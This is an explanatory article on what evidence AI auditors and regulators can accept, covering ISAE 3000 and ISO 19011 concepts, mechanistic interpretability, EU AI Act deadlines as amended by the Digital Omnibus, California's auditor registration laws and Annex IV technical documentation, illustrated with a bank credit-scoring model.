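# What Evidence Regulators Can Accept in AI Audits, and Whether Mechanistic Interpretability Meets the Standard

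## What is an AI audit, and what counts as evidence in one?

An AI audit is a systematic, independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. People commission audits when they have to rely on a claim they cannot check themselves, such as the claim that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a chatbot will not help anyone build a weapon. The practice is young. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) contrasts it with finance and healthcare, where auditors already have established tools, metrics and procedures.

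AI auditors therefore borrow much of their vocabulary from older kinds of auditing, mostly from two documents. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), also known as ISO 19011, is the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to auditing how organisations run themselves. The *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), comes from accountancy and covers checks on anything other than past financial results, such as performance indicators or compliance with a law. National bodies reprint this standard, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did in *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Accountants tend to keep the word "audit" for financial statements and call work under ISAE 3000 an "assurance engagement",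 but in AI "audit" covers both kinds of work.

### Audit, evaluation, conformity assessment and certification

A bank might use a model to score loan applicants. The model calculates each score from the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the bank lends to people who score above a cut-off.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. For example, the bank's data scientists carry out an evaluation if they run the model on last year's borrowers and count how often it wrongly predicted a default. An evaluation doesn't have to involve an outsider or set a pass mark. The paper uses "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as the bank's statement that it trained the model on no data from before 2020.

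An audit adds criteria, independence and a conclusion. An audit firm might start with the bank's written policy that the model's error rates for men and women must not differ by more than two percentage points, collect evidence, and report whether the bank follows the policy. The data scientists' evaluation could well be part of that evidence.

A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product or AI system meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, classes credit scoring as high-risk, so the company that provides the model will have to complete an assessment once the duties for high-risk systems apply. The law sets the criteria, which cover risk management, data governance and a technical file as well as error rates. In some cases the provider does the assessment itself. In others a notified body,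 an organisation designated by an EU member state to do assessments, examines the technical file and the development process, as Verma and colleagues describe.

In certification, an independent body issues a certificate stating that something meets a published standard. Often it certifies a management system, which ISO defines as an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for reaching those objectives. A certificate could show that the bank has sound procedures for testing its models without showing whether this particular model scores people correctly.

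### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, an auditor and a conclusion. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the subject itself, such as the bank's lending, from information about it, such as the bank's report that its error gap is 1.4 points. Accountants call the audit an attestation engagement if the bank measures the gap and the auditor checks the bank's figure, and a direct engagement if the auditor measures the gap.

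The scope of the audit also matters. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions that come from treating one part of a system as the whole. For example, the scoring model may treat men and women alike while loan officers overrule it more often for women. An auditor who looked only at the model would miss this.

Criteria are the benchmarks used to measure the subject of an audit. Under ISAE 3000, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the report's readers. If the criteria are unsuitable and the auditor cannot get them changed, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. This is an obstacle for AI audits because a claim like "the model is fair" is not a suitable criterion. Fairness has several measures that conflict, so someone has to choose one before the audit starts. For example, if men and women default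 on loans at different rates, a useful lending model normally cannot give both groups equal approval rates and equal error rates.

ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. An engineer's recollection that a fairness test went well is a weak candidate for audit evidence until the auditor finds something to check it against. Evidence can support or contradict the client's claims, and under ISAE 3000 even a client's refusal to supply a statement can count as evidence.

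ISO sorts audits into three types by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the bank's internal auditors examine the model. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest does so, as when the bank audits the firm that supplied the model. Third-party audits include those by certification bodies and those that a statute or regulator requires. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not see internal audits as credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results.

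The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to reach findings, then weighs all the findings to reach a conclusion. Some evidence may be unavailable, for example because the firm that supplied the bank's model refuses the auditor access to it. If no other procedure fills the gap, the auditor has three options under ISAE 3000: issue a qualified conclusion that makes an exception for the missing part, issue a disclaimer stating that the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, or withdraw from the job.

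### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

ISAE 3000 requires "sufficient appropriate evidence". In the text published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. The auditor is likely to need more evidence when there is a higher risk that the bank's figures are wrong, and less when the evidence is better. But more evidence may not make up for poor quality. If the bank drew its test cases only from people it had already lent to, the auditor learns little about the people it turned away, however large the sample is.

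The standard also offers rules of thumb for reliability, with the caution that they have important exceptions:

- Evidence from outside the client is more reliable than evidence from inside.
- Internal evidence gains weight where the client's controls over it work.
- What the auditor observes directly is better than what the auditor infers or hears about.
- A document is better than an oral account.

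In the bank's case, these rules rank the auditor's own run of the model above the bank's test report, and the test report above an interview with the engineer who wrote it. Different kinds of evidence that agree ordinarily give more assurance together than each item would alone. When two sources disagree, the auditor has to work out what further procedures would resolve the conflict.

The auditor must ask management for signed statements, but these never provide sufficient appropriate evidence on their own. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement, and the auditor offers no conclusion about whether the process will keep working afterwards.

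Few auditors could judge a neural network without help. ISAE 3000 lets them use the work of an expert from another field, but they must check the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the field well enough to evaluate the work, and consider whether it is adequate for the audit. Relevant questions include whether the assumptions are reasonable, the source data are accurate, and the expert's field generally accepts the method. The auditor keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion. A specialist in the internals of neural networks would most likely take part in an audit on these terms, so the auditor would also have to deal with disagreement among such specialists about their methods.

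None of this adds up to a formula. Whether the evidence suffices is, in the end, a matter of professional judgement.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives its readers. ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion in positive form, for example that the bank complied with the lending law in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to matter to the people who rely on the report. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk and states in negative form that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the bank broke the law.

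The two sentences also require different work. For limited assurance, the auditor of the credit model might interview the people who run it, read their validation report and check that quarterly default figures move in the expected direction. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to examine the bank's controls over those figures and confirm, not just by asking, that the bank had put them into practice. The auditor would probably test more cases, and with enough precision to catch a material error. Even for limited assurance, if something suggests that the bank's figures may be materially wrong, the auditor must investigate until the matter is settled.

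Readers can easily infer too much from the negative form. If auditors report "We found no sign of bias" after two weeks with the model, how much that means depends heavily on where they looked. For this reason, a limited assurance report ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does, and the auditor must state in it that the assurance is substantially lower. Neither level comes with a percentage; according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text, the planned level of assurance is "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification". Brundage and colleagues have proposed a four-level scale for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

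### Five tests for evidence about AI

The IAASB and ISO wrote their standards for every kind of organisation, so general terms such as "relevant" and "reliable" give little guidance when the evidence is a benchmark score or a diagram of a model's internals. The five working tests below are more specific. This reference drew them from auditing practice, and no statute lists them together.

1. The evidence bears on the legal requirement. Under the ISO definition, information with no relevance to the criteria is not audit evidence at all. If the law entitles rejected applicants to the reasons for their rejection, the bank cannot meet that duty with an accuracy figure, however high.

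2. A second competent person can repeat it. ISO wants auditors who work independently of one another to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, and its 2018 edition presented the evidence-based approach as the route to "reliable and reproducible" conclusions. ISAE 3000 asks for a file from which an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the job could understand what the first auditor did. Repeating the work is a stricter demand than understanding it: two people who put the same question to the same model should come back with the same answer.

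3. Someone has measured its error rate, meaning how often the method raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real fault. This goes further than ISAE 3000, which leaves such matters to judgement. The reason for asking is that auditors know from long experience how far to trust a bank statement, and nobody has comparable experience with a new technique for examining AI. A researcher could plant a known bias in some copies of the credit model, leave others clean, and count how many the technique sorts correctly.

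4. The auditor can trace it to a fixed version of the system. Brundage and colleagues point out that a conclusion that was accurate at the time may mislead within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change their behaviour. If the bank retrains its model every month, a test of the March version is evidence about April only if someone has established what changed in between. ISAE 3000 has a similar rule for evidence that auditors carry over from earlier engagements.

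5. Its intended reader can use it. That reader may be a regulator, the bank's board or a court. ISAE 3000 requires an informative summary of the work, which should be neither so short as to be ambiguous nor overstated. A heat map of a network's activity may satisfy a researcher and give a bank supervisor nothing on which to decide.

Evidence can do well on some of these and badly on others. The bank's signed statement that version 4.2 of its model complies with the law names a version, addresses the requirement and is easy to read, but nobody knows how often such statements are wrong.

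### Access to the model, and mechanistic interpretability

The evidence an auditor can gather depends first on how much access the developer gives. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough for a useful experiment on the bank's model, in which the auditor submits invented pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and compares their scores. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes in turning a particular input into an output. Grey-box access covers arrangements in between.

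Brundage and colleagues treat black-box access as the minimum. They expect greater assurance to require more access, such as the raw scores behind each output, the weights and activations, or permission to modify the model. They also want auditors to see incident reports and decision logs and to interview staff. Neither this organizational evidence nor access to the model can substitute for the other. An auditor could have all the weights of the bank's system and never learn that a manager had waived the pre-release check.

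White-box access is almost all an auditor needs to understand a simple model. If the bank's model is a formula with twenty coefficients, the auditor can read off how much each input counts. But a large neural network may have billions of weights, and an auditor could not work out how it uses its inputs by reading them one by one.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable, and for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. They then test the proposed explanation, typically by altering those components and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, a mechanistic finding might be that the network infers an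 applicant's probable ethnicity from postcode and spending habits, and that the credit score depends on the result. This work generally needs white-box access, and its central difficulty is faithfulness, which is how closely the proposed explanation matches what the model computes.

An audit does not need such an explanation. Verma and colleagues define auditability as whether a system can be evaluated systematically and independently against set standards, even if no one can explain how it works, though they say explainability helps. The auditor in the running example could decide from outputs and records alone whether the bank keeps to its two-point limit. Evidence from inside the model would help that auditor if it let them settle a question that outputs and records leave open, or check the limit more reliably.

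## How have legal deadlines turned AI evaluation into compliance work?

The ISO and IAASB standards describe good evidence but do not require an AI company to produce any. Laws do, each from a particular date. Before that date, a developer decides what to measure, when to stop testing and whether to tell anyone. After it, an authority can ask for certain results and fine a company that lacks or misstates them.

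Most of the dates come from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved several of these dates in July 2026. The table includes those changes and the main dates in California and New York.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU: bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
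| 2 August 2025 | EU: duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models |
| 1 January 2026 | California: Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) |
| 2 August 2026 | EU: fines for providers of general-purpose models; duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market |
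| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act, on developers of the most capable models |
| 2 December 2027 | EU: duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | EU: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 1 January 2029 | California: only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with state law |
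| 2 August 2030 | EU: last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

### What the European dates have meant for testing

The first deadline required little testing. A company can usually tell from a system's purpose whether it scores citizens' social behaviour or infers employees' emotions, so companies mostly had to list the systems they used and their purposes.

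Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the content used for training, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For the first year, the Commission could not fine them, and its AI Office, which supervises these models, worked with providers on how to meet the rules. From 2 August 2026, the same discussions could lead to enforcement action and fines, as TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* noted just before the change. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone that date.

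Companies that buy models have also started asking for test results. Guru Sethupathy of Optro, which sells software for AI governance, told TechTarget that buyers should look for documentation of tests for bias, hallucination and drift (a gradual change in how a model performs). Andreas Splittgerber, a lawyer at Reed Smith, cautioned that a model's documentation can run to hundreds of pages and is hard to evaluate, so buyers should run their own tests too. The amended Act will entitle some buyers to help from the original provider. According to a summary on Mondaq, if a company modifies someone else's system and so becomes the legal provider of a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it expressly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

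Since 2 December 2026, the legality of some AI systems has depended partly on test evidence. A new ban covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it built the system for that purpose, or if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lawmakers describe adequate safeguards as ones that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways.

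Red-teamers, who attack systems to find their faults, already measure something close to this. They might try a thousand prompts and count how many get past the filter. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note dated 3 December from an Irish law firm, advises providers to assess and document whether the output is foreseeable and reproducible, keep evidence of the safeguards and their testing, and have a process for acting on reports of misuse.

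The lawmakers did not set a pass mark. If three prompts in a thousand succeed, the provider has to argue that this is a sufficient reduction. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices do not help because they date from February 2025, before this ban existed. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Testing also creates a legal risk, because a tester may produce illegal material while checking for it. Under the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming for child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence.

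### The missing standards

Most of the AI Act's testing duties concern high-risk systems, and lawmakers counted on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. According to Splittgerber, the law defines outcomes in broad terms, while the standards are meant to give organisations a clear list of how to reach them. Without that list, the bank with the credit-scoring model has to guess which measure of accuracy a supervisor will accept.

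European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, which they also missed. A working paper from the Council of the EU gives the second deadline as August 2026, but the standards bodies had published only one of the standards by then, so they were late by either date.

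The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for giving companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported the delay at the time and added that several member states had yet to designate enforcement bodies. Legal 500 noted on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had consulted on a draft but still had not adopted the final text.

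In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support tools were in place, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They signed the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. Until that last week, companies were right to prepare for the August deadline in case it stood.

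The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again. Legal 500 tells companies not to plan on another extension.

So far the only harmonised standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it on 30 July 2026. It took legal effect when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management. A bank that follows EN 18286 can therefore show that it has sound procedures for testing its credit model, but it has no harmonised standard for the test itself, because all the others were still under development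 in October, according to European Parliament Research.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind, since the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Instead, it points providers to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### The dispute over delay

In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers wrote that they moved the dates because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. They wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification. Banks were among those who welcomed the change, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

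The case for waiting is fairly strong for evaluation in particular. If every provider chooses its own metrics, supervisors cannot easily compare the results, and a provider may have to repeat its tests once the standard arrives. Companies were also using substitutes. Andrew Gamino-Cheong of Trustible told TechTarget that some wrongly believe an ISO 27001 certificate for information security or an ISO 42001 certificate for AI management shows that they comply with the AI Act.

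Critics mainly object to how the Act treats systems already on the market. Under Article 111, most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties apply fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that hiring software, for example, may stay outside the Act indefinitely if a company puts it on the market before 2 December 2027 and never substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". He and Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory expected it to encourage companies to launch risky systems early.

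They commented in April 2026, before the text was final, but the final version confirms what they said about the exemption. Under the recitals, it covers a whole "type and model", so a provider that has lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off can keep selling units of the same design without additional certification. The original Act also contained the exemption, with a single cut-off of 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved the cut-off to the dates on which the duties begin, which gives systems for uses such as hiring another 16 months to qualify and AI in regulated products another 24.

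It is much harder to say how many systems will escape the Act. Lagodinsky and Vranken gave no figures for early launches, and software changes more often than a lift does. A hiring tool that its vendor redesigns every year would soon come under the Act. Much depends on what counts as a significant change. A bank that retrains its credit model every month, for example, needs to know whether retraining counts. The exemption could also discourage vendors that want to stay outside the Act from redesigning their tools, even if a new design would treat applicants more fairly.

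Exempt systems must still obey other laws, such as those against discrimination. But the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, calls existing legislation insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. For example, it can be difficult to find out whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone. Exempt providers also don't have to compile the Act's technical documentation, so anyone who later investigates their systems may have much less information.

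The argument that standards must come first supports a later starting date, but not a permanent exemption for older systems. Parliament and the Council could have given all older systems a later deadline, as they did for those intended for public authorities, which have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Meanwhile, countries were setting up national enforcement. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reported on 12 November that Germany had put its framework in place, with the financial supervisor BaFin responsible for AI in regulated financial services. Ireland has designated 15 authorities, according to William Fry. If the bank in the running example were German, it would now know that BaFin will ask for its evidence, but not yet which technical standards that evidence should follow.

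### California's rules for auditors

American states have concentrated on developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, for example, requires certain developers to adopt safety frameworks and report safety incidents. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed two laws that a summary on Mondaq describes as the first regulatory framework for AI auditors in the United States. AB 1405 requires auditors to register. SB 813 creates an additional, voluntary status, the Independent Verification Organization, for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks.

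Neither law requires an audit. A company still has some reason to commission one, because under SB 813 a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI model may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive.

On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The Government Operations Agency, the state body in charge, must now publish the criteria for Independent Verification Organizations by 1 May 2027. The Mondaq summary gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the auditor registry opens. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to make recommendations on bolder measures, including placing verifiers on site at AI companies. Registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029, so auditors will have more than a year to register voluntarily.

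Today a researcher with no licence can test a model and call the result an audit. From 2029, anyone in California who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must first register and file a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, and they may not take the job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Some academic specialists will probably find it easier to assist a registered firm than to register themselves.

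### The same test as a research paper and as a compliance file

Suppose a researcher and the bank's compliance officer both test the credit model on last year's borrowers. They find that its error rates for men and women differ by 1.4 percentage points overall, and by 3.1 points among borrowers under 25.

The researcher would probably write the paper about the 3.1 points, because this result is more interesting and perhaps nobody had looked for it before. But checking more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If the researcher checks 20 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Careful researchers correct for this or disclose how many groups they checked, and other teams can try to repeat the finding.

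Article 9 of the AI Act will require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, so the compliance officer has to choose the criteria first. If the bank's criterion is an overall gap of no more than two points, the model passes with a gap of 1.4. Fixing the criterion beforehand stops the bank from trying several measures and filing the most flattering one. But the test may then leave out the 3.1-point gap among young borrowers, and the officer who has seen that gap must decide whether a file that omits it would mislead the supervisor.

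The file also has to identify the exact version of the model tested, whereas a paper can describe its subject as the bank's lending model in spring 2026 and readers will mostly accept that. Article 111 is a further reason to keep a precise history of changes, because a provider that claims the exemption for an older system will need to show that the design has not changed significantly since the first unit reached the market.

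A researcher may delete raw outputs after publishing a paper, but registered auditors in California will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. In the EU, the AI Office can order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also demand access to the system, copy records during an inspection, and record interviews with staff. An inspector could therefore see failed runs that a researcher would leave out of a paper.

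Auditors also bear more personal responsibility than researchers do. Researchers share the credit for a paper with their coauthors and publish a correction if it contains an honest mistake. Under AB 1405, an audit report must include a signed and dated compliance statement, along with the results, the limits of the audit and the measures needed to fix any deficiencies. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the state's Attorney General.

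The EU's AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request. The company is free to ignore the request, but if it answers, it can be fined for anything incorrect or misleading. When the Office asks by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day the company fails to comply. These powers cover only some AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others, including the bank's.

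All this changes what a developer gains from testing. Finding a surprising fault helps a researcher's career, but the bank's compliance officer mainly needs the system to pass. If every result may reach an inspector, a cautious company might run only the tests the law requires and skip exploratory ones, which are often how people find faults that no criterion anticipated. The penalties for misleading answers do little to prevent this, because a company can truthfully say it has no results from tests it didn't run.

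## What must the file on a high-risk system contain under the EU AI Act?

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to compile technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use. The file must show that the system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, clearly enough for a national authority or a notified body to judge. It must include test reports, which makes it harder for providers to avoid bad results by skipping tests. The provider must keep the file up to date and, under Article 18, hold it ready for the authorities for ten years after the system reaches the market.

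Annex IV of the Act lists the file's minimum contents under nine points. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page reproduces the list, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the surrounding articles with the July 2026 changes marked. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, did not change the nine points. Small and medium-sized companies could already cover them more briefly on a simplified form, which the Commission must design and notified bodies must accept. The July changes extended this option to small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

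### A file for the credit model

Suppose the bank in the running example built its own credit model. It is then both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The table shows what the bank might file under each heading and the article that the heading mainly serves.

| Annex IV heading | What the bank might file |
|---|---|
| 1. General description (Article 13) | The purpose (scoring applications for consumer loans), version 4.2 and how it differs from 4.1, the software and hardware it works with, the instructions for loan officers |
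| 2(a) Development | The steps the team followed, and any pre-trained model or outside tool it used |
| 2(b) Design | What the model predicts, why the team chose its inputs, what training optimises, which trade-offs the bank accepted |
| 2(c) Architecture | A diagram of the path from application form to score, and the computing resources used |
| 2(d) Data (Article 10) | Where the records of past borrowers came from, whom they leave out, how the team labelled defaults and removed errors |
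| 2(e) Human oversight (Article 14) | An assessment of whether loan officers can understand, question and overrule a score |
| 2(f) Planned changes | The plan for monthly retraining, with limits on how far a new version may differ |
| 2(g) Testing (Articles 9, 10 and 15) | Test data, metrics, logs and signed reports, including the comparison of men and women |
| 2(h) Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Protection against tampering with the training data or the model |
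| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control (Articles 12 to 15) | Expected accuracy overall and by group, known limits, foreseeable harms, the input data the model needs |
| 4. Choice of metrics (Article 15) | Why these measures suit a lending model |
| 5. Risk management (Article 9) | The risks the bank identified, what it did about each, and what risk remains |
| 6. Changes made | A history of versions |
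| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards the bank followed, and its own solutions wherever it followed none |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the bank takes responsibility for compliance |
| 9. After launch (Article 72) | A plan for tracking defaults, complaints and changes in performance |

Much of this is ordinary engineering paperwork. The Commission will also publish guidance with a voluntary template for the last heading, but its deadline is 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for credit scoring.

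Point 2(f) matters to a bank that retrains its model every month. A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The bank therefore has a strong reason to describe its retraining in advance. It might commit to using the same inputs and type of model, keeping the error gap below two points, and filing a test report for each new version. If the bank writes only that it will retrain as needed, a supervisor could reasonably doubt that it foresaw any specific change.

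### The "general logic" of the system

Point 2(b) comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works. The provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is meant to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It must also describe the expected output and any trade-offs it made to meet the legal requirements.

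If the bank's model is a formula with twenty coefficients, the bank can print the formula. If the model is a neural network, the bank has to decide how detailed the description should be. It could write that the network uses 200 facts about an applicant to estimate the probability of default within a year, and explain why the team chose those facts. That would describe the designers' choices but not what the network learned from the data.

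This shallower kind of description seems to be enough under the annex, which places general logic under "design specifications", beside other decisions a designer makes and can write down. The phrase about parameters is harder to interpret. Engineers use "parameters" for the weights set during training, and the Act uses the word this way elsewhere, when it refers to fitting a model's "learnable parameters". On that reading, the bank would have to explain the relevance of perhaps millions of numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone could. A more workable reading is that "parameters" means the factors the design takes into account, such as income and existing debts.

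The Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the duty to draw up the file, and could settle the question in them. Until it does, a cautious bank would describe its design choices fully and add any evidence it has of which inputs affect the score.

### Helping people to interpret a score

Under point 2(e), the file must contain an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's output. Articles 13 and 14 set out what these measures should achieve. Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain an output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to notice malfunctions,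 resist relying on the system automatically, and overrule it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available".

The bank might give its loan officers a screen that shows the score, the three facts that lowered it most, and a warning when an applicant looks unlike anyone in the training data. Its engineers could find the three facts with an attribution method, which estimates how much each input contributed to the score. Some of these methods only involve changing the inputs and measuring how the score changes, so no one needs to look inside the model.

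A screenshot would be weak evidence that the screen works. Since 2(e) calls for an assessment, the bank could give its officers 200 old applications, including 40 that the model had scored wrongly, and count how many of the 40 they caught with and without the screen. If they caught 12 either way, the screen did not help them oversee the model, even if they found it clear.

Rejected applicants have a separate right to an explanation. EduVerse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated law, describes this right, set out in Article 86, as covering individual decisions based on systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then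 ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

The explanation required by Article 86 covers one person's case rather than the general logic of the whole system, which is documented under Annex IV. The bank might tell an applicant that the model gave her 540 points against a cut-off of 600, mainly because of two missed payments, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. She could then dispute the missed payments. Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, so if the bank had bought the model, it would need the vendor's instructions to give her such an answer.

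The answer could also be accurate but leave out what matters most. If the bank's network inferred ethnicity from postcode and spending habits, a list of influential inputs might include "postcode" without revealing the inference. An applicant reading it would have little reason to suspect discrimination.

Under these provisions, loan officers should be able to interpret a score, applicants to understand a decision, and authorities to assess compliance. None of the provisions names an interpretability method, so a provider may use coefficients, worked examples, attribution scores or an analysis of the model's internals. Findings about circuits could in principle go into the file, but Annex IV does not require them.

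This openness is useful because a law that prescribed today's methods would soon be out of date. The Commission can also amend Annex IV in light of technical progress to require more later. But two banks that bought the same model could use different attribution methods, give the same applicant different reasons, and both claim to comply.

Article 13 of the Act requires correct instructions for use, and Article 99 allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of a company's worldwide turnover for misleading information. The bank is therefore responsible for the truth of what it tells the authorities about its model, even though no provision specifies how to check that an explanation is faithful.

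### Signed reports and the choice of metrics

Under point 2(g), the file must describe the testing procedures, the data used, and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. It must also contain the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The signatures show an inspector whom to question, and the logs allow the inspector to check the reports against the test runs.

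The compliance officer's model met the bank's overall limit but had a wider error gap among borrowers under 25. Leaving out the second result would be hard to defend. Point 2(g) requires "all" test reports, which includes any report on the younger borrowers. Point 3 separately requires the degree of accuracy for specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and the bank lends to people under 25.

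Annex IV does not list the groups that a provider must check, so a bank that never checked how its system treats younger borrowers would have no results for them to file. Article 10 partly addresses this by requiring providers to examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but providers still decide much of what to look for.

Point 4 requires the provider to justify its choice of metric, which matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 past borrowers defaulted. A model that predicts that nobody will ever default classifies 9,500 of them correctly, so its accuracy is 95%, but it is useless because it identifies no defaulters. A second model identifies 350 of the 500 defaulters and wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 who repaid. It classifies 350 + 8,550 = 8,900 borrowers correctly, so its accuracy is only 89%. The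 bank would prefer the second model, and the file should explain why it reports the share of defaulters caught (70%) and the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged (10%) instead of relying on accuracy alone.

The law sets no figure for any of these. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires the provider to set its own metrics and thresholds before testing.

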